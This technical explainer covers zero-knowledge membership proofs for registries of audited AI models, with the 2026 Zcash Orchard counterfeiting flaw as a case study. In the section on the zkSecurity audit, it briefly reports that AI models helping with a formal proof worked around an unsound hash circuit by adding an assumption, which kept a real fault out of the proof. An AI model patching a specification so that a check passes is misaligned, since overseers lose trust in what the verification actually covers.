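# Proving that an AI model, dataset or certificate is on an audited list without revealing which entry it is

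## What has to be proved, and the cryptography it uses

A zero-knowledge membership proof lets one party convince another that an item is on a list without showing which item it is. The list may be public. ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise such proofs, gives the example of a bank that must satisfy a regulator that a new client is a citizen of the country, but would rather not name the client. Zcash, a digital currency, uses the same technique to let a user spend a coin without revealing which one. For artificial intelligence, the list would be a registry of models, datasets or evaluation certificates that have passed an auditor's checks, with one entry for each. A developer could then prove that its model, dataset or certificate is on the registry without revealing which entry it is.

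For example, a registry lists eight audited models, and a developer sells a hospital a tool that runs on one of them. The hospital's purchasing rules allow only audited models, so the developer has to show that its model is among the eight, but it does not want to say which. Naming the model would reveal the developer's supplier to competitors and show an attacker which model's weaknesses to study.

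There is a simple way to do this with an ordinary digital signature. The auditor signs a statement that the holder of a certain key has a listed model, without naming the model, and the developer gives the statement to the hospital. But two customers who compare notes can see that they hold the same statement, and the auditor, who wrote it, knows which model it refers to. The IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, describes this weakness in SD-JWT, its November 2025 standard for credentials whose holders disclose only some of the fields. Issuing a batch of different copies keeps customers from matching them, but a customer can still pass a copy back to the issuer, who will recognise it. With a membership proof, even the auditor and the hospital together cannot tell from the proof which of the eight entries the developer has, as long as the developer guards its own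 secrets.

### Digests and commitments

Models run to many gigabytes and their owners often keep them secret, so a registry lists their digests instead. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a digest, a short string of fixed length (256 bits for SHA-256). Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same digest. A good hash function is also collision resistant, meaning that nobody can find two different files with the same digest.

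A digest depends on a file's exact bytes. If a developer rounds a model's weights to save memory, or saves them in another format, the new file has a different digest and counts as a different model in the registry. The weights alone also don't determine what a model computes. In *Sable* (2026), a design for proving that a language model produced a given output, the registry publishes a commitment to the weights together with a digest of every constant outside them, such as exponents, shifts, biases and lookup tables.

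A commitment fixes a message without revealing it. The committer takes a message $m$, draws a random number $\rho$ and publishes $\mathrm{Commit}(m;\rho)$. Hiding means that nobody can learn anything about $m$ from the published value. Binding means that the committer cannot later open it to a different message. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that binding stops a company from switching to another model after passing an audit, even though nobody outside ever sees the weights. A plain digest binds but does not hide, because without the random number, anyone who suspects what the message is can hash their guess and compare.

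The commitment that turns up most often in work on membership proofs is Pedersen's. It uses an elliptic curve, which for present purposes is a set of points that one can add together, and two points $G$ and $H$ on it for which nobody knows the number $x$ with $H = xG$. To commit to a number $v$, draw a random $r$ and publish

$$C = vG + rH.$$

Because $r$ is uniformly random, $rH$ is a uniformly random point, and so is $C$, whatever the value of $v$. The commitment is therefore perfectly hiding, meaning that even unlimited computing power would not reveal $v$ from $C$. Binding rests on the assumption that nobody can find $x$. Someone who could open $C$ as both $(v, r)$ and $(v', r')$, with $v \neq v'$, would have $(v - v')G = (r' - r)H$ and could divide to find $x$. *Curve Trees* (Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp, 2023) also uses the fact that adding $\delta H$ for a random $\delta$ turns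 $C$ into a fresh commitment to the same $v$, which an outsider cannot link to $C$.

### The eight entries as a tree

Ralph Merkle's hash tree, from around 1980, compresses a list into one digest. Hashing each of the eight entries gives the leaves $L_1$ to $L_8$. Hashing the leaves in neighbouring pairs gives $N_{12}$, $N_{34}$, $N_{56}$ and $N_{78}$, hashing those in pairs gives $N_{1234}$ and $N_{5678}$, and hashing these two together gives the root $R$. The auditor signs and publishes $R$, which is 256 bits long however many entries the registry has.

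Suppose the developer's model is entry 6. To convince someone that it sits under $R$, the developer hands over the entry and three hashes: $L_5$, $N_{78}$ and $N_{1234}$. The verifier hashes the entry to get $L_6$ and then works upwards:

$$N_{56} = H(L_5 \,\|\, L_6), \qquad N_{5678} = H(N_{56} \,\|\, N_{78}), \qquad R' = H(N_{1234} \,\|\, N_{5678}).$$

If $R'$ equals $R$, the entry is on the list. The three hashes are the path. The path grows by one hash each time the registry doubles, so a registry of a million entries needs about twenty hashes.

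The hashing must distinguish leaves from inner nodes. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, does this by putting one tag in front of leaves and another in front of inner nodes before hashing them. Without the tags, a cheat could claim that the string $L_5 \,\|\, L_6$ is an entry, since its hash is $N_{56}$, and offer a path of two hashes that passes verification. *PrivaDE* also writes each entry's position into its leaf, so that nobody can claim two different entries for the same position.

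An ordinary path does not hide the entry. The verifier sees the entry itself, and would learn its place in the list even without seeing it, because the order in which to join the hashes depends on that place. For entry 6, the path's hashes go on the left, then the right, then the left. Writing 1 for left and 0 for right, from the top of the tree down, gives 101, which is five in binary and therefore the sixth place when counting from zero. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft for a new kind of website certificate, uses this sort of proof. Its checking procedure takes the entry's index and hash as inputs, which suits a browser that needs to know which site it has reached. *Trust but Verify* (2021), on data sharing between transport companies and cities, hashes a random number into every leaf so that a path reveals nothing about the other seven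 items, but this does not hide entry 6 itself.

### The statement with the entry hidden

The way out is to keep the path and prove that one has it. The public part of the statement consists of the root $R$ and a fresh commitment $C$. The secret part, which cryptographers call the witness, consists of the entry $e$, its path $\pi$ and the random number $r$ inside $C$. The developer proves that it knows a witness that satisfies

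$$\{(e, \pi, r) : \mathrm{Path}(e, \pi) = R \;\wedge\; C = \mathrm{Com}(e; r)\}.$$

In this notation, everything before the colon is secret and everything else is public. The relation holds when the commitment $C$ contains an element of the list whose root is $R$. Campanelli and colleagues write the same relation over the full list $S$, as $c = \mathrm{Com}(x; r)$ with $x \in S$. They distinguish it from the older zero-knowledge set, in which the list is secret and the element is public. A zero-knowledge set would suit an auditor who wants to answer "is this model on your list?" without publishing the list.

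To prove the relation, the developer writes the check as a circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications over a finite field. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes the general method, in which the circuit takes public inputs and a secret witness, and the prover shows that it knows a witness that makes every equation hold. For the eight-entry registry, the circuit contains one hash for the leaf, three for the path, three switches that put each pair in the right order, and the equation for $C$. The switch settings reveal the entry's position, so they are part of the witness. The hashes take the most computation, and designers have tried other ways of compressing a list, each with its own assumptions.

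In early proofs of this kind, the verifier sent random challenges and the prover answered them. The Fiat–Shamir technique replaces each challenge with a hash of the messages so far, so the prover can compute the whole proof alone and send it as one string.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Completeness is the modest requirement. If the developer has a listed entry, the right path and the right random number, the hospital's check passes.

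Plain soundness is not enough for this relation, because it guarantees only that a suitable witness exists when the verifier accepts, and here one always exists. A Pedersen commitment hides perfectly, so for any point $C$ and any entry $e$ there is some $r$ that makes $C$ a commitment to $e$. In this sense, "$C$ contains a listed entry" is true of every point anyone could send, including one from a fraudster with no model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) uses SHA-256 to illustrate the difference between a witness existing and the prover having one. It is trivial to prove that two different 257-bit inputs share a digest, because there are more such inputs than digests, but much harder to produce the two inputs.

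The hospital therefore needs knowledge soundness, which means that for every efficient prover whose proofs pass, there is an efficient algorithm, the extractor, that obtains a witness from that prover, except with negligible probability. Nobody runs the extractor in practice, but its existence makes precise the idea that a successful prover must have the witness. If the developer's proof passes, the extractor yields an entry $e$, a path and a random number. If $e$ were not among the eight entries, its path would still lead to the root computed from those eight, so at some step two different inputs would have the same hash. Because $C$ is binding, the developer cannot later open it to anything but $e$. The hospital is relying on the proof system, the hash function and the commitment, and a failure in any of them would let a false claim through.

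Zero knowledge is also defined indirectly. An algorithm called the simulator, given only $R$ and $C$, must be able to produce proofs that nobody can tell from genuine ones. Anything the hospital could work out from the developer's proof, it could also work out from a simulated proof, which is made without any secret.

This guarantee is strong, but it covers only what the proof reveals, not what the hospital knows from other sources. With eight entries, a blind guess is right one time in eight. If five of the eight are image classifiers and the tool writes text, the anonymity set shrinks to the three remaining entries. Those entries also have to be real, because an auditor could pad the registry with seven invented models, and the proof would then hide nothing from that auditor. Payment systems use much larger sets. Campanelli and colleagues measure their scheme on sets of $2^{32}$ entries,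 more than four billion, which is far more than any registry of audited AI models will have.

### What the bare statement leaves out

Nothing so far ties the proof to the developer. The registry is public, so anyone can download the eight entries, rebuild the tree, pick entry 6 and compute its path. Because the relation requires only knowledge of a listed entry, a firm with no model of its own could produce a valid proof.

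The remedy is to tie each entry to a secret. In Semaphore, an open-source system for anonymous group membership, the circuit derives a public key from the member's secret, hashes the key to get the leaf, and checks the path from that leaf. A bystander who copies the leaf still lacks the secret that the circuit needs. For a registry, the developer would create a key pair before the audit, and the auditor would list a hash of the model's digest together with the public key. The developer should generate the secret, because an auditor who generated it could impersonate any firm on the list. *zk-creds*, by Rosenberg, White and colleagues, uses a related design for personal credentials. According to Mohnblatt's summary in *Paper Speedrun*, each credential is a Pedersen commitment on a public list, and the holder shows it by proving that the list contains it and that the values inside meet some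 condition.

A developer could still lend its key to another firm, and the loan is hard to notice because the proof hides which member made it. Semaphore addresses this with a nullifier, a tag made by hashing the member's private key with a "scope", which is a label for the occasion. The same key in the same scope always gives the same tag, and tags from different scopes look unrelated. *BioBind* (2026), which uses the Semaphore pattern for identity checks, describes the effect as one stable pseudonym per application. If a registry sets the scope to its own name and the current month, ten firms using one borrowed key will all show the same tag, but an honest developer's customers can match their tags too. Giving every customer its own scope prevents that matching, but it also prevents anyone from finding borrowed keys by comparing customers' tags.

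Entries also need salt, a random value hashed along with the content. Some of the eight models are probably free to download. If the auditor listed their bare digests, the hospital could hash a few dozen likely candidates, compare the results with the registry, and soon know what several of the entries stand for. Certificates are even easier to guess, since they may contain little more than a name, a date and a grade. The owner's public key can't replace the salt if the developer uses that key anywhere else. The IETF standard requires a new, unpredictable salt for every claim and recommends at least 128 random bits. It also requires that undisclosed salts stay impossible to learn or guess. Guessing is also a good reason to compute the nullifier from the private key, because if the tag were computed from the model's digest alone, the hospital could try candidates until one matched.

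The proof must also resist replay, since anyone who receives it can forward it. The hospital's IT contractor, for example, could send the developer's proof to another buyer and pose as a firm with an audited model. To prevent this, the customer first sends a request containing a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the developer binds the proof to that request. Under Fiat–Shamir this adds almost no work, because the challenges come from a hash and the developer can include the request in the hash's input. *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026), a scheme for location-based search, ties each proof to one session in this way. The request should also name the customer. Otherwise a dishonest customer could pass another buyer's nonce to the developer as its own and forward the resulting proof to that buyer.

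This kind of binding covers only the data included in the hash. In the search scheme, tying a proof to the session did not tie it to the results the server returned in that session, so the full version adds a Merkle root of the results to the same hash. Similarly, a membership proof tied to the hospital's request does not cover the answers the tool gives the next morning.

The developer could prove membership without the commitment $C$, but including it lets later proofs refer to the same value. *Zero-knowledge proofs for set membership* (Benarroch, Campanelli and colleagues, 2023) builds its systems around this idea. One proof shows that the value in a public commitment is on the list, and another, which can come from a different proof system, shows that the value in the same commitment has some property. Because the commitment is binding, both proofs must concern the same value, which is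 why ZKProof calls commitments a "secure glue". The developer can also compute the slow membership proof once and reuse it. White (2024), in *zk-creds*, a poster on the credential system of that name, gives membership as the typical slow proof to reuse and reports that showing a credential takes less than 150 milliseconds. The developer should, however, make a new $C$ for each customer. Otherwise two customers could compare commitments and learn that they bought the same model.

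With all of this in place the statement is longer. Write $d$ for the model's digest, $k$ for the developer's private key, $pk$ for the public key that follows from it, $s$ for the salt, $\sigma$ for the scope and $T$ for the nullifier. The developer proves that it knows $d$, $k$, $s$, $\pi$ and $r$ such that

$$\mathrm{Path}\big(H(d \,\|\, pk \,\|\, s),\, \pi\big) = R, \qquad C = \mathrm{Com}(d; r), \qquad T = H(\sigma \,\|\, k),$$

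and it mixes the customer's request into the challenges. $R$, $C$, $\sigma$, $T$ and the request are public.

In the middle equation, $C$ holds a digest of the weights, but a later proof about the model's behaviour has to work with the weights themselves. Proving in a circuit that many gigabytes of weights hash to $d$ takes a lot of computation. An auditor who wants the registry to support later proofs would do better to list, from the start, a commitment that those proofs can open directly.

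### On the list, properly audited, and in use

The hospital cares about the answers its staff will get, but a valid membership proof shows only that the entry is on the list, and only if the hospital has the auditor's genuine root.

Careful use of trees and commitments cannot ensure that the audit itself was meaningful. Luck and colleagues trained models that scored over 99% on the data an auditor used and under 30% on fresh data from the same source, even though every cryptographic step was done correctly. Such a model would qualify for the registry and could prove its membership as easily as an honestly trained one.

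The third thing to prove is that the listed model is the one in use. The proof that a model is on the list does not show this, because the developer needs only the key, the salt and the digest to make it, and could have deleted the weights. A proof of inference is also needed, to show that a particular output came from the model in a particular commitment. AI researchers have built systems that come close to the hospital's case. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a bank proves to an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model, while keeping the weights private. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), a trusted registrar fixes commitments to a model's weights in advance, and each proof carries a request identifier tied to the input.

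Both put the model's identity in the public part of the statement, the bank as a digest and the registrar as a model identifier, so the bank's auditor knows which approved model it is dealing with. *Sable* reveals more. Each proof reopens the one weight commitment in the registry, and the proofs are not zero-knowledge, so the system suits only models whose weights are public. To serve the hospital's developer, any of these designs would have to move the identifier into the witness, add a path to the registry's root, and ensure that nothing else in the proof reveals the model.

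The other obstacle is speed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, rates proofs of inference as still needing research and development because generating them is far too slow for the largest models. It found that none of the four vendors it examined sells them.

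## Zcash: hidden membership in use, and the flaw found in 2026

Zcash has used hidden membership proofs for payments since it began in October 2016. It keeps a public ledger, and every computer that runs its full software, called a node, checks every payment. *Zcash Protocol Specification* (Hopwood, Bowe and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an implementation of Zerocash, an earlier design for anonymous payments, combined with the open payments Bitcoin uses. Private money sits in a shielded pool, where the ledger does not show who paid whom or how much. Zcash has opened four of these pools, named Sprout, Sapling, Orchard and Ironwood. The flaw found in 2026 was in Orchard, which opened in May 2022 and at its height held nearly 88% of all shielded money.

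### What a private payment proves

Orchard's developers call a coin a note. An early design draft, *Orchard straw-protocol*, writes a note as

$$(g_d,\ pk_d,\ v,\ \rho,\ \psi,\ rcm).$$

The first two values are points on an elliptic curve and make up the owner's address. The amount is $v$, and the last three values distinguish the note from others and hide its contents. The ledger shows only a commitment to the note. All the commitments are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and every network node can compute the tree's root.

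The owner has a key $ak$ for checking the owner's signatures and a key $nk$ for computing nullifiers. A commitment to both keys gives a number, $ivk$, and multiplying $g_d$ by $ivk$ gives $pk_d$, so the address follows from the keys.

To pay someone, the owner makes a proof about an old note, which the payment uses up, and a new note, which it creates. Zcash calls the pair an action and uses a single circuit for both halves. The circuit requires that:

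1. The old note's commitment is a leaf of the tree with the public root $rt$. The path is part of the payer's secret input.
2. The payer's keys fit the note's address, which means that $ivk = \mathrm{Commit}(ak, nk)$ and $pk_d = [ivk]\,g_d$. The square brackets stand for multiplying a point by a number.
3. The nullifier $nf$ is the one that $nk$ and the old note determine.
4. The public key $rk$ is a randomised copy of $ak$. The payer signs the payment with the private key that matches $rk$.
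5. The new note's commitment $cm^{new}$ is well formed, and a Pedersen commitment $cv$ contains the old amount minus the new one.

The values $rt$, $nf$, $rk$, $cm^{new}$ and $cv$ are public, and everything else stays with the payer. A node that receives the payment verifies the proof and the signature, then looks for $nf$ among the nullifiers already used in that pool. If it finds $nf$ there, someone is trying to spend a note twice, and the node rejects the payment. Otherwise it records $nf$ and adds $cm^{new}$ to the tree. The spent note's leaf stays in the tree permanently, because no node knows which leaf it is.

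Adding Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. Nodes use this to check that a whole transaction balances. They learn the net amount that enters or leaves the pool, but not the amount of any single payment.

In the Zcash Foundation's node software, the Orchard tree has a depth of 32, so it has room for about 4.3 billion notes and each proof covers a path of 32 hashes, compared with three for the eight-entry registry. All the actions in a transaction share one proof, made with a proof system called Halo 2, and its length grows by a fixed amount with each action, according to the Zcash Foundation's *shielded_data.rs*. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm, audited a private payment system that uses smaller trees, with a depth of 20 and room for about a million leaves each, and starts a new tree whenever the current one is full. If a registry started a new tree every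 year and each proof used one tree's root, a developer would be hidden only among the entries from a single year.

### The same parts in a model registry

Most of the payment carries over to the registry described earlier.

| Orchard payment | Registry of audited models |
|---|---|
| Commitment to a note | Entry: a hash of the model's digest, the developer's public key and a salt |
| Root that every node computes | Root that the auditor signs |
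| Keys that fit the note's address | Private key that fits the public key in the entry |
| Nullifier, one per note for ever | Tag, a limited number per entry per month |
| Signature over the payment | Binding to the customer's request |
| New note and amounts | No counterpart, since only the auditor adds entries |

The nullifier needs the most change. An Orchard nullifier depends only on the note and its owner's key, so each note has exactly one, which is right for money but useless to a developer who has to convince a new customer every week. The remedy is to hash in the period and a counter. Write $L$ for the entry's leaf, $k$ for the developer's private key, $\sigma$ for the month and $i$ for a secret counter. The developer publishes

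$$T = H(k \,\|\, L \,\|\, \sigma \,\|\, i), \qquad 1 \le i \le n,$$

and the circuit checks the range of $i$ along with everything else. With $n = 20$, each entry has twenty tags a month, and nobody without $k$ can tell that two of them belong together. A twenty-first proof would have to repeat a tag.

This eases the problem of borrowed keys by limiting the lending. A developer that lends its key to another firm has to share its twenty proofs with that firm. The lending stays hidden, because customers cannot match tags as they could with a single monthly tag.

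The ceiling only works if someone collects the tags. Every Zcash node sees every nullifier, but hospitals don't see each other's paperwork, so they would have to send each tag to a shared board, perhaps run by the auditor, and refuse any tag already on it. Whoever runs the board would see how many proofs the whole registry produced that month and when each arrived.

Payment circuits accept dummy notes, which wallets add to pad a transaction, and a registry must not copy this feature. Penumbra, another private network, has a similar circuit, and pseudocode for it by the audit firm zkSecurity shows that it checks the Merkle path only when the amount is above zero. This is harmless for payments because a note with no value can't buy anything. A model has no amount, and if a registry's engineers adapted such a circuit by setting every amount to zero, it would skip the check and accept models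 that are not on the list.

### The missing constraint

In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a Swiss non-profit that works on Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for weaknesses in the protocol using both the newest AI tools and ordinary methods. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used it to review the Orchard circuit, found the flaw on 29 May, and reported it that night to the engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL). *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby also wrote a complete exploit with the model's help, which produced unlimited counterfeit money on a private test network.

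The fault was in the second check on the list above, the multiplication $pk_d = [ivk]\,g_d$. A circuit multiplies a point by a number through a long chain of doublings and additions. The prover supplies the intermediate values, and the constraints must ensure they are correct. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the constraints forced every step in the middle part of the chain to use the same base point, but did not force that point to be $g_d$. A dishonest payer could therefore supply false values and still pass the check.

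That check ties a note to its owner's keys. Without it, the third and fourth checks still held, but the keys they checked could be unrelated to the note. A payer could spend one note several times, with a different nullifier each time, so no node would detect the repeat. A payer who had learned the contents of someone else's note could also spend it. Orchard had been open to both attacks since 31 May 2022.

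Engineers call such a circuit under-constrained. The fault is hard to catch by testing because honest software always fills in the right values, so its proofs pass whether or not the constraint is there. The missing constraint makes a difference only when a prover tries to cheat. BlockSec (2026), a security firm, notes that the flaw survived several audits and that any system built on zero-knowledge circuits could contain a similar one. However, not every review covered the circuit. *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021), completed before Orchard opened, covered the specification and the code but not the circuit part of the Orchard code.

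The corresponding equation in a registry derives the public key in the entry from the developer's private key. If an engineer left it out, every test with honest developers would still succeed, but a listed developer could invent a new private key whenever it ran out of tags. So could anyone else who had learned an entry's digest and salt, such as a former employee of the developer.

The developers fixed the flaw by adding a constraint that makes the first base point in the loop equal the true one. The existing constraints carry that equality through the rest of the loop. Installing the fix took more work, because any change to a circuit changes the verifying key, the data that every node uses to check proofs. The engineers first had the network reject everything that touched Orchard, starting on the evening of 1 June in North America. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending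 vulnerability* (2026) explains that the engineers froze the pool first because a patch would have revealed too much about the flaw to an attacker, and that their first attempt at the freeze failed. Orchard reopened with the corrected circuit on 3 June, five days after the discovery.

Zcash could do this quickly because its nodes must agree with one another, and a node that kept the old rules would be cut off from the network. A hospital that checks membership proofs has no such pressure to update. Its software will keep accepting forgeries for as long as it has the old verifying key, so a registry needs a way to withdraw verifying keys as well as entries.

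zkSecurity (2026) audited the corrected circuit for a week from 8 June, on behalf of the Tachyon Foundation. Its two consultants found nothing that endangered Orchard. They also restated the whole Orchard action circuit in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved it sound and complete. Nothing mechanical connects that restatement to the code that Zcash runs, however. The consultants translated the circuit by hand with help from AI models, and one translated part shows how a fault can slip through. The hash circuit was unsound for empty messages, and the models got around this by requiring every message to have at least one piece. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the change did no harm there, but it kept a real fault out of the proof.

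A team building a registry circuit might well use the same library, and would need to know what the audit left out. The library includes a circuit for SHA-256, the hash that many registries would use for their digests. Orchard does not use this circuit, the audit excluded it, and zkSecurity says it has serious soundness problems. The library's routine for multiplying a fixed point by a secret number has a subtler problem. When a programmer passes one secret to two multiplications, no constraint forces both to use the same number, though the programmer may assume they do. Orchard does not rely on the two numbers being equal, but a registry might if it derived both its commitment and its tag from one secret in this way.

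### Whether anyone used the flaw

The proofs cannot show whether anyone exploited the flaw. They hide the witness, and any false value that satisfied the faulty circuit was a valid witness for it. The nullifier from a second spend also looks as random as any other. The flaw exposed nobody's private data, but because that privacy stayed intact, even someone with a full copy of the ledger from May 2022 to June 2026 cannot tell honest Orchard payments from any forged ones.

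Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier. It had escaped some of the world's best cryptographers for years, Hornby was a specialist with the newest tools, and the developers fixed it within days. These facts suggest that few people could have found it, but the first is weaker evidence than it seems, since a thief who found the flaw would not have published it. Others were certainly searching. In March 2026, according to Crypto Valley Journal, an AI-assisted researcher had found a critical fault in Zcash's older node software that had gone unnoticed for about six years. Wilcox and colleagues advise users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's.

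Evidence from outside the proofs can help a little. In their advisory, the developers report looking for suspicious patterns in how transactions split and recombine notes, but they call the results inconclusive because normal private payments vary so much. Theft would leave a better trace, since the rightful owner would eventually try to spend the note and fail, though the owner might suspect a stolen key rather than the flaw.

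### The turnstile

A count that does not depend on the proofs limited the doubt. Money is private inside a pool, but the amounts entering and leaving it are public. *Prohibit Negative Shielded Chain Value Pool Balances* (Bowe and Hopwood, 2019) defines a pool's balance as everything that has entered minus everything that has left, and proposes a rule that forbids the balance from going below zero. Zcash's developers call this the turnstile. The Zcash Foundation notes that such rules keep the supply of money fixed even if a shielded pool has a vulnerability.

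Suppose 100 coins have entered a pool, none has left, and a counterfeiter makes 20 more inside. The notes in the pool now add up to 120 coins, but only 100 can leave, so the counterfeit coins cannot increase the total supply outside the pool.

The turnstile does not make holders safe. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* says that genuine money can move on while anything counterfeit stays stranded. That is true of the total but not necessarily of any particular coin, because the rule counts amounts and cannot tell one note from another. If a counterfeiter withdraws 20 counterfeit coins first, the last honest holders will find the pool's balance at zero and 20 of their own coins stuck inside. The advisory lists this among the possible consequences. The turnstile also cannot detect theft, since a stolen coin adds nothing to the total.

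The shortage also shows only if everyone tries to take their coins out. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* acknowledges that some notes will never move because their wallets are lost. If the owners of 25 of the 100 coins have lost their keys, the counterfeiter can take out 20 and everyone else can still withdraw. The total supply stays correct because the counterfeiter's 20 coins take the place of coins that others lost.

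The developers used the turnstile to resolve the problem as far as they could. On 28 July 2026 they opened a new pool, Ironwood, which runs a formally verified version of the Orchard circuit, and from then on Orchard could only release money. Ironwood has its own tree and set of nullifiers (Zcash, 2026), so a forged Orchard note cannot pass as an Ironwood one. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* says that nobody can inspect the inside of a pool, and that the question "can only be answered at the pool's edge". Two days after the opening, Galaxy, an investment firm, reported about 410,000 coins in Ironwood and 3.29 million still in Orchard. By late November Ironwood held roughly 85% of all shielded money, according to CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026). Moving coins reduces privacy somewhat, because the ledger records each amount that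 crosses, and anyone who moves an unusual amount is easier to recognise.

### What a registry could count

A registry has no money to count, so the simplest substitute is to count tags. Eight entries with twenty proofs each a month can produce at most 160 tags, so a 161st on the board would mean that somebody had forged a proof. Like the turnstile, this check works even if the circuit is faulty, because counting tags doesn't rely on the proofs. It is also just as coarse, since if the eight developers use 60 tags in a month, 100 forged ones would fit under the limit. A smaller allowance makes the check more sensitive but leaves honest developers less room to take on customers.

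A tighter count would compare the board's total with the number of proofs the developers say they issued. The developers can report their combined total without revealing their separate figures. Each pair agrees on a large random number, which one adds to its own figure and the other subtracts. Each published figure then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the figures are added, leaving the true total. If the developers report 60 proofs and the board has 75 tags, at least 15 tags have no honest explanation. The count would not show which 15, and a developer could hide a friend's forgeries by reporting too many proofs.

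In other respects, a registry can recover from such a flaw more easily than Zcash. Every accepted Zcash payment adds a note to the tree, so a forged payment creates a forged coin that someone can spend later. Only the auditor adds entries to a registry, so a forged membership proof doesn't change the list. Once the circuit is fixed and customers have the new verifying key, old forgeries can't support new claims, so a registry needs no counterpart to Ironwood.

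A registry could also check whether past proofs were genuine, which Zcash could not do because it does not know who made which payment. The hospital knows its supplier, and it can keep the public values from the original proof: the root, the commitment, the tag and its own request. After a repair, it can ask the developer to prove the same statement again with the corrected circuit. An honest developer that kept its random numbers and its counter can do so without revealing anything new, but a firm that got its tag from a false key cannot, because no true witness fits that tag. This only works if developers keep those secrets for as long as anyone relies on the proof, because the hospital cannot tell a developer that has lost them from one that cheated.

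Attackers can also forge proofs if the underlying mathematics fails, even when every constraint is in place. On 26 November 2026 Zakura, a team that builds Zcash software, urged holders to move the roughly 400,000 coins still in Sapling, whose proofs depend on a technique called elliptic-curve pairings. It cited a reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis and unconfirmed rumours of advances in factoring large numbers. The Block's *The time to prepare for a cryptographic breakthrough is before it happens* (2026) reports that Zakura considers a practical break of pairings highly speculative, but such a break would let an attacker forge Sapling proofs. Users' keys and the commitments to their notes do not depend on pairings, so the developers could keep those records and replace the proof system if they froze the pool before an attack. An auditor whose entries did not depend on pairings could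 likewise keep its list and change only the proofs.

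## Other constructions and the assumption each rests on

At least four constructions can hide which entry is being used without a Merkle path inside a circuit. Each replaces the path with an algebraic equation that only listed entries satisfy. They differ in speed, size and, most importantly, the mathematical problem that must stay hard for them to be secure.

Let $e$ be the developer's registry entry, treated as a number, and let $E = eG + rH$ be a fresh Pedersen commitment to it. All four constructions prove that $E$ contains a listed entry. A separate proof about the number inside $E$ must then cover the private key, the salt and the tag. That proof takes only a few hashes, while a path through a million entries would add about twenty.

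### Signed entries

An auditor can sign each entry instead of hashing the entries into a tree. The developer then proves that it knows a signature on the entry in $E$ without revealing the entry or the signature. Ordinary signatures take many constraints to check in a circuit. *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2002) presents signatures suited to such proofs without a circuit. The signer can also sign a value it sees only as a commitment, so an auditor could sign a developer's private key without learning it. ZKPROV builds on signed entries to tie a model to a dataset signed by an authority.

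Camenisch, Chaabouni and shelat (2008), in *Efficient Protocols for Set Membership and Range Proofs*, applied the idea to public lists. Their equation uses a pairing, a function that takes a point from each of two elliptic-curve groups and satisfies $\langle aP, bQ\rangle = \langle P, Q\rangle^{ab}$. It lets anyone check a product of two secret numbers while seeing only points. The auditor draws a secret $x$, publishes $X = xG_2$, and signs each entry $e$ by publishing

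$$A_e = \frac{1}{x+e}\,G_1.$$

The developer takes the signature on its own entry, multiplies it by a random $v$ to get $V = vA_e$, and proves that it knows $e$, $r$ and $v$ such that

$$\langle V, X\rangle = \langle V, G_2\rangle^{-e}\,\langle G_1, G_2\rangle^{v}, \qquad E = eG + rH.$$

Both sides of the pairing equation equal $\langle G_1, G_2\rangle^{vx/(x+e)}$. Because $v$ is random, $V$ is a random point and reveals nothing about $e$. Besides $E$, the proof is one point and four numbers, which take 176 bytes on the widely used curve BLS12-381, however long the list is.

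Security rests on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which in this setting means that nobody can use the published signatures to compute one for a new number. In the original protocol, the verifier signs the list and has no reason to cheat itself. In a registry, the auditor signs, and anyone who stole the signing key $x$ could approve any model.

Adding an entry takes one signature, but removing one requires the auditor to choose a new key and sign all the remaining entries again, because the auditor cannot take back a signature. The auditor could also sign an extra entry without anyone noticing. With a Merkle tree, anyone could detect an extra entry by recomputing the root from the published list.

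### RSA accumulators

An accumulator compresses a whole list into one number and gives each entry a short companion number, its witness. The RSA version works with remainders after division by a modulus $n$, the product of two large primes. Each entry has to be a prime number, which the auditor can arrange by hashing the entry with a counter until the result is prime. With a public base $g$, the accumulator and the witness for entry $e_i$ are

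$$A = g^{e_1 e_2 \cdots e_N} \bmod n, \qquad w_i = g^{\prod_{j \neq i} e_j} \bmod n.$$

The witness leaves out its own entry, so raising it to that entry gives the accumulator: $w_i^{e_i} = A \bmod n$.

Take $n = 77$, $g = 2$ and the entries 13 and 17. The witness for 13 is $2^{17} \bmod 77 = 18$, the witness for 17 is $2^{13} \bmod 77 = 30$, and the accumulator is $2^{221} \bmod 77 = 46$. Squaring 18 repeatedly gives $18^2 = 16$, $18^4 = 25$ and $18^8 = 9$, all modulo 77, so

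$$18^{13} = 18^8 \cdot 18^4 \cdot 18 = 9 \cdot 25 \cdot 18 = 4050 \equiv 46 \pmod{77}.$$

In the same way $30^{16} \equiv 58$, and $30^{17} \equiv 58 \cdot 30 = 1740 \equiv 46$.

The entries have to be prime because anyone with a witness for a composite entry could compute a witness for each of its factors. If 15 were on the list with witness $w$, then $w^5$ would pass as a witness for 3, since $(w^5)^3 = w^{15} = A$.

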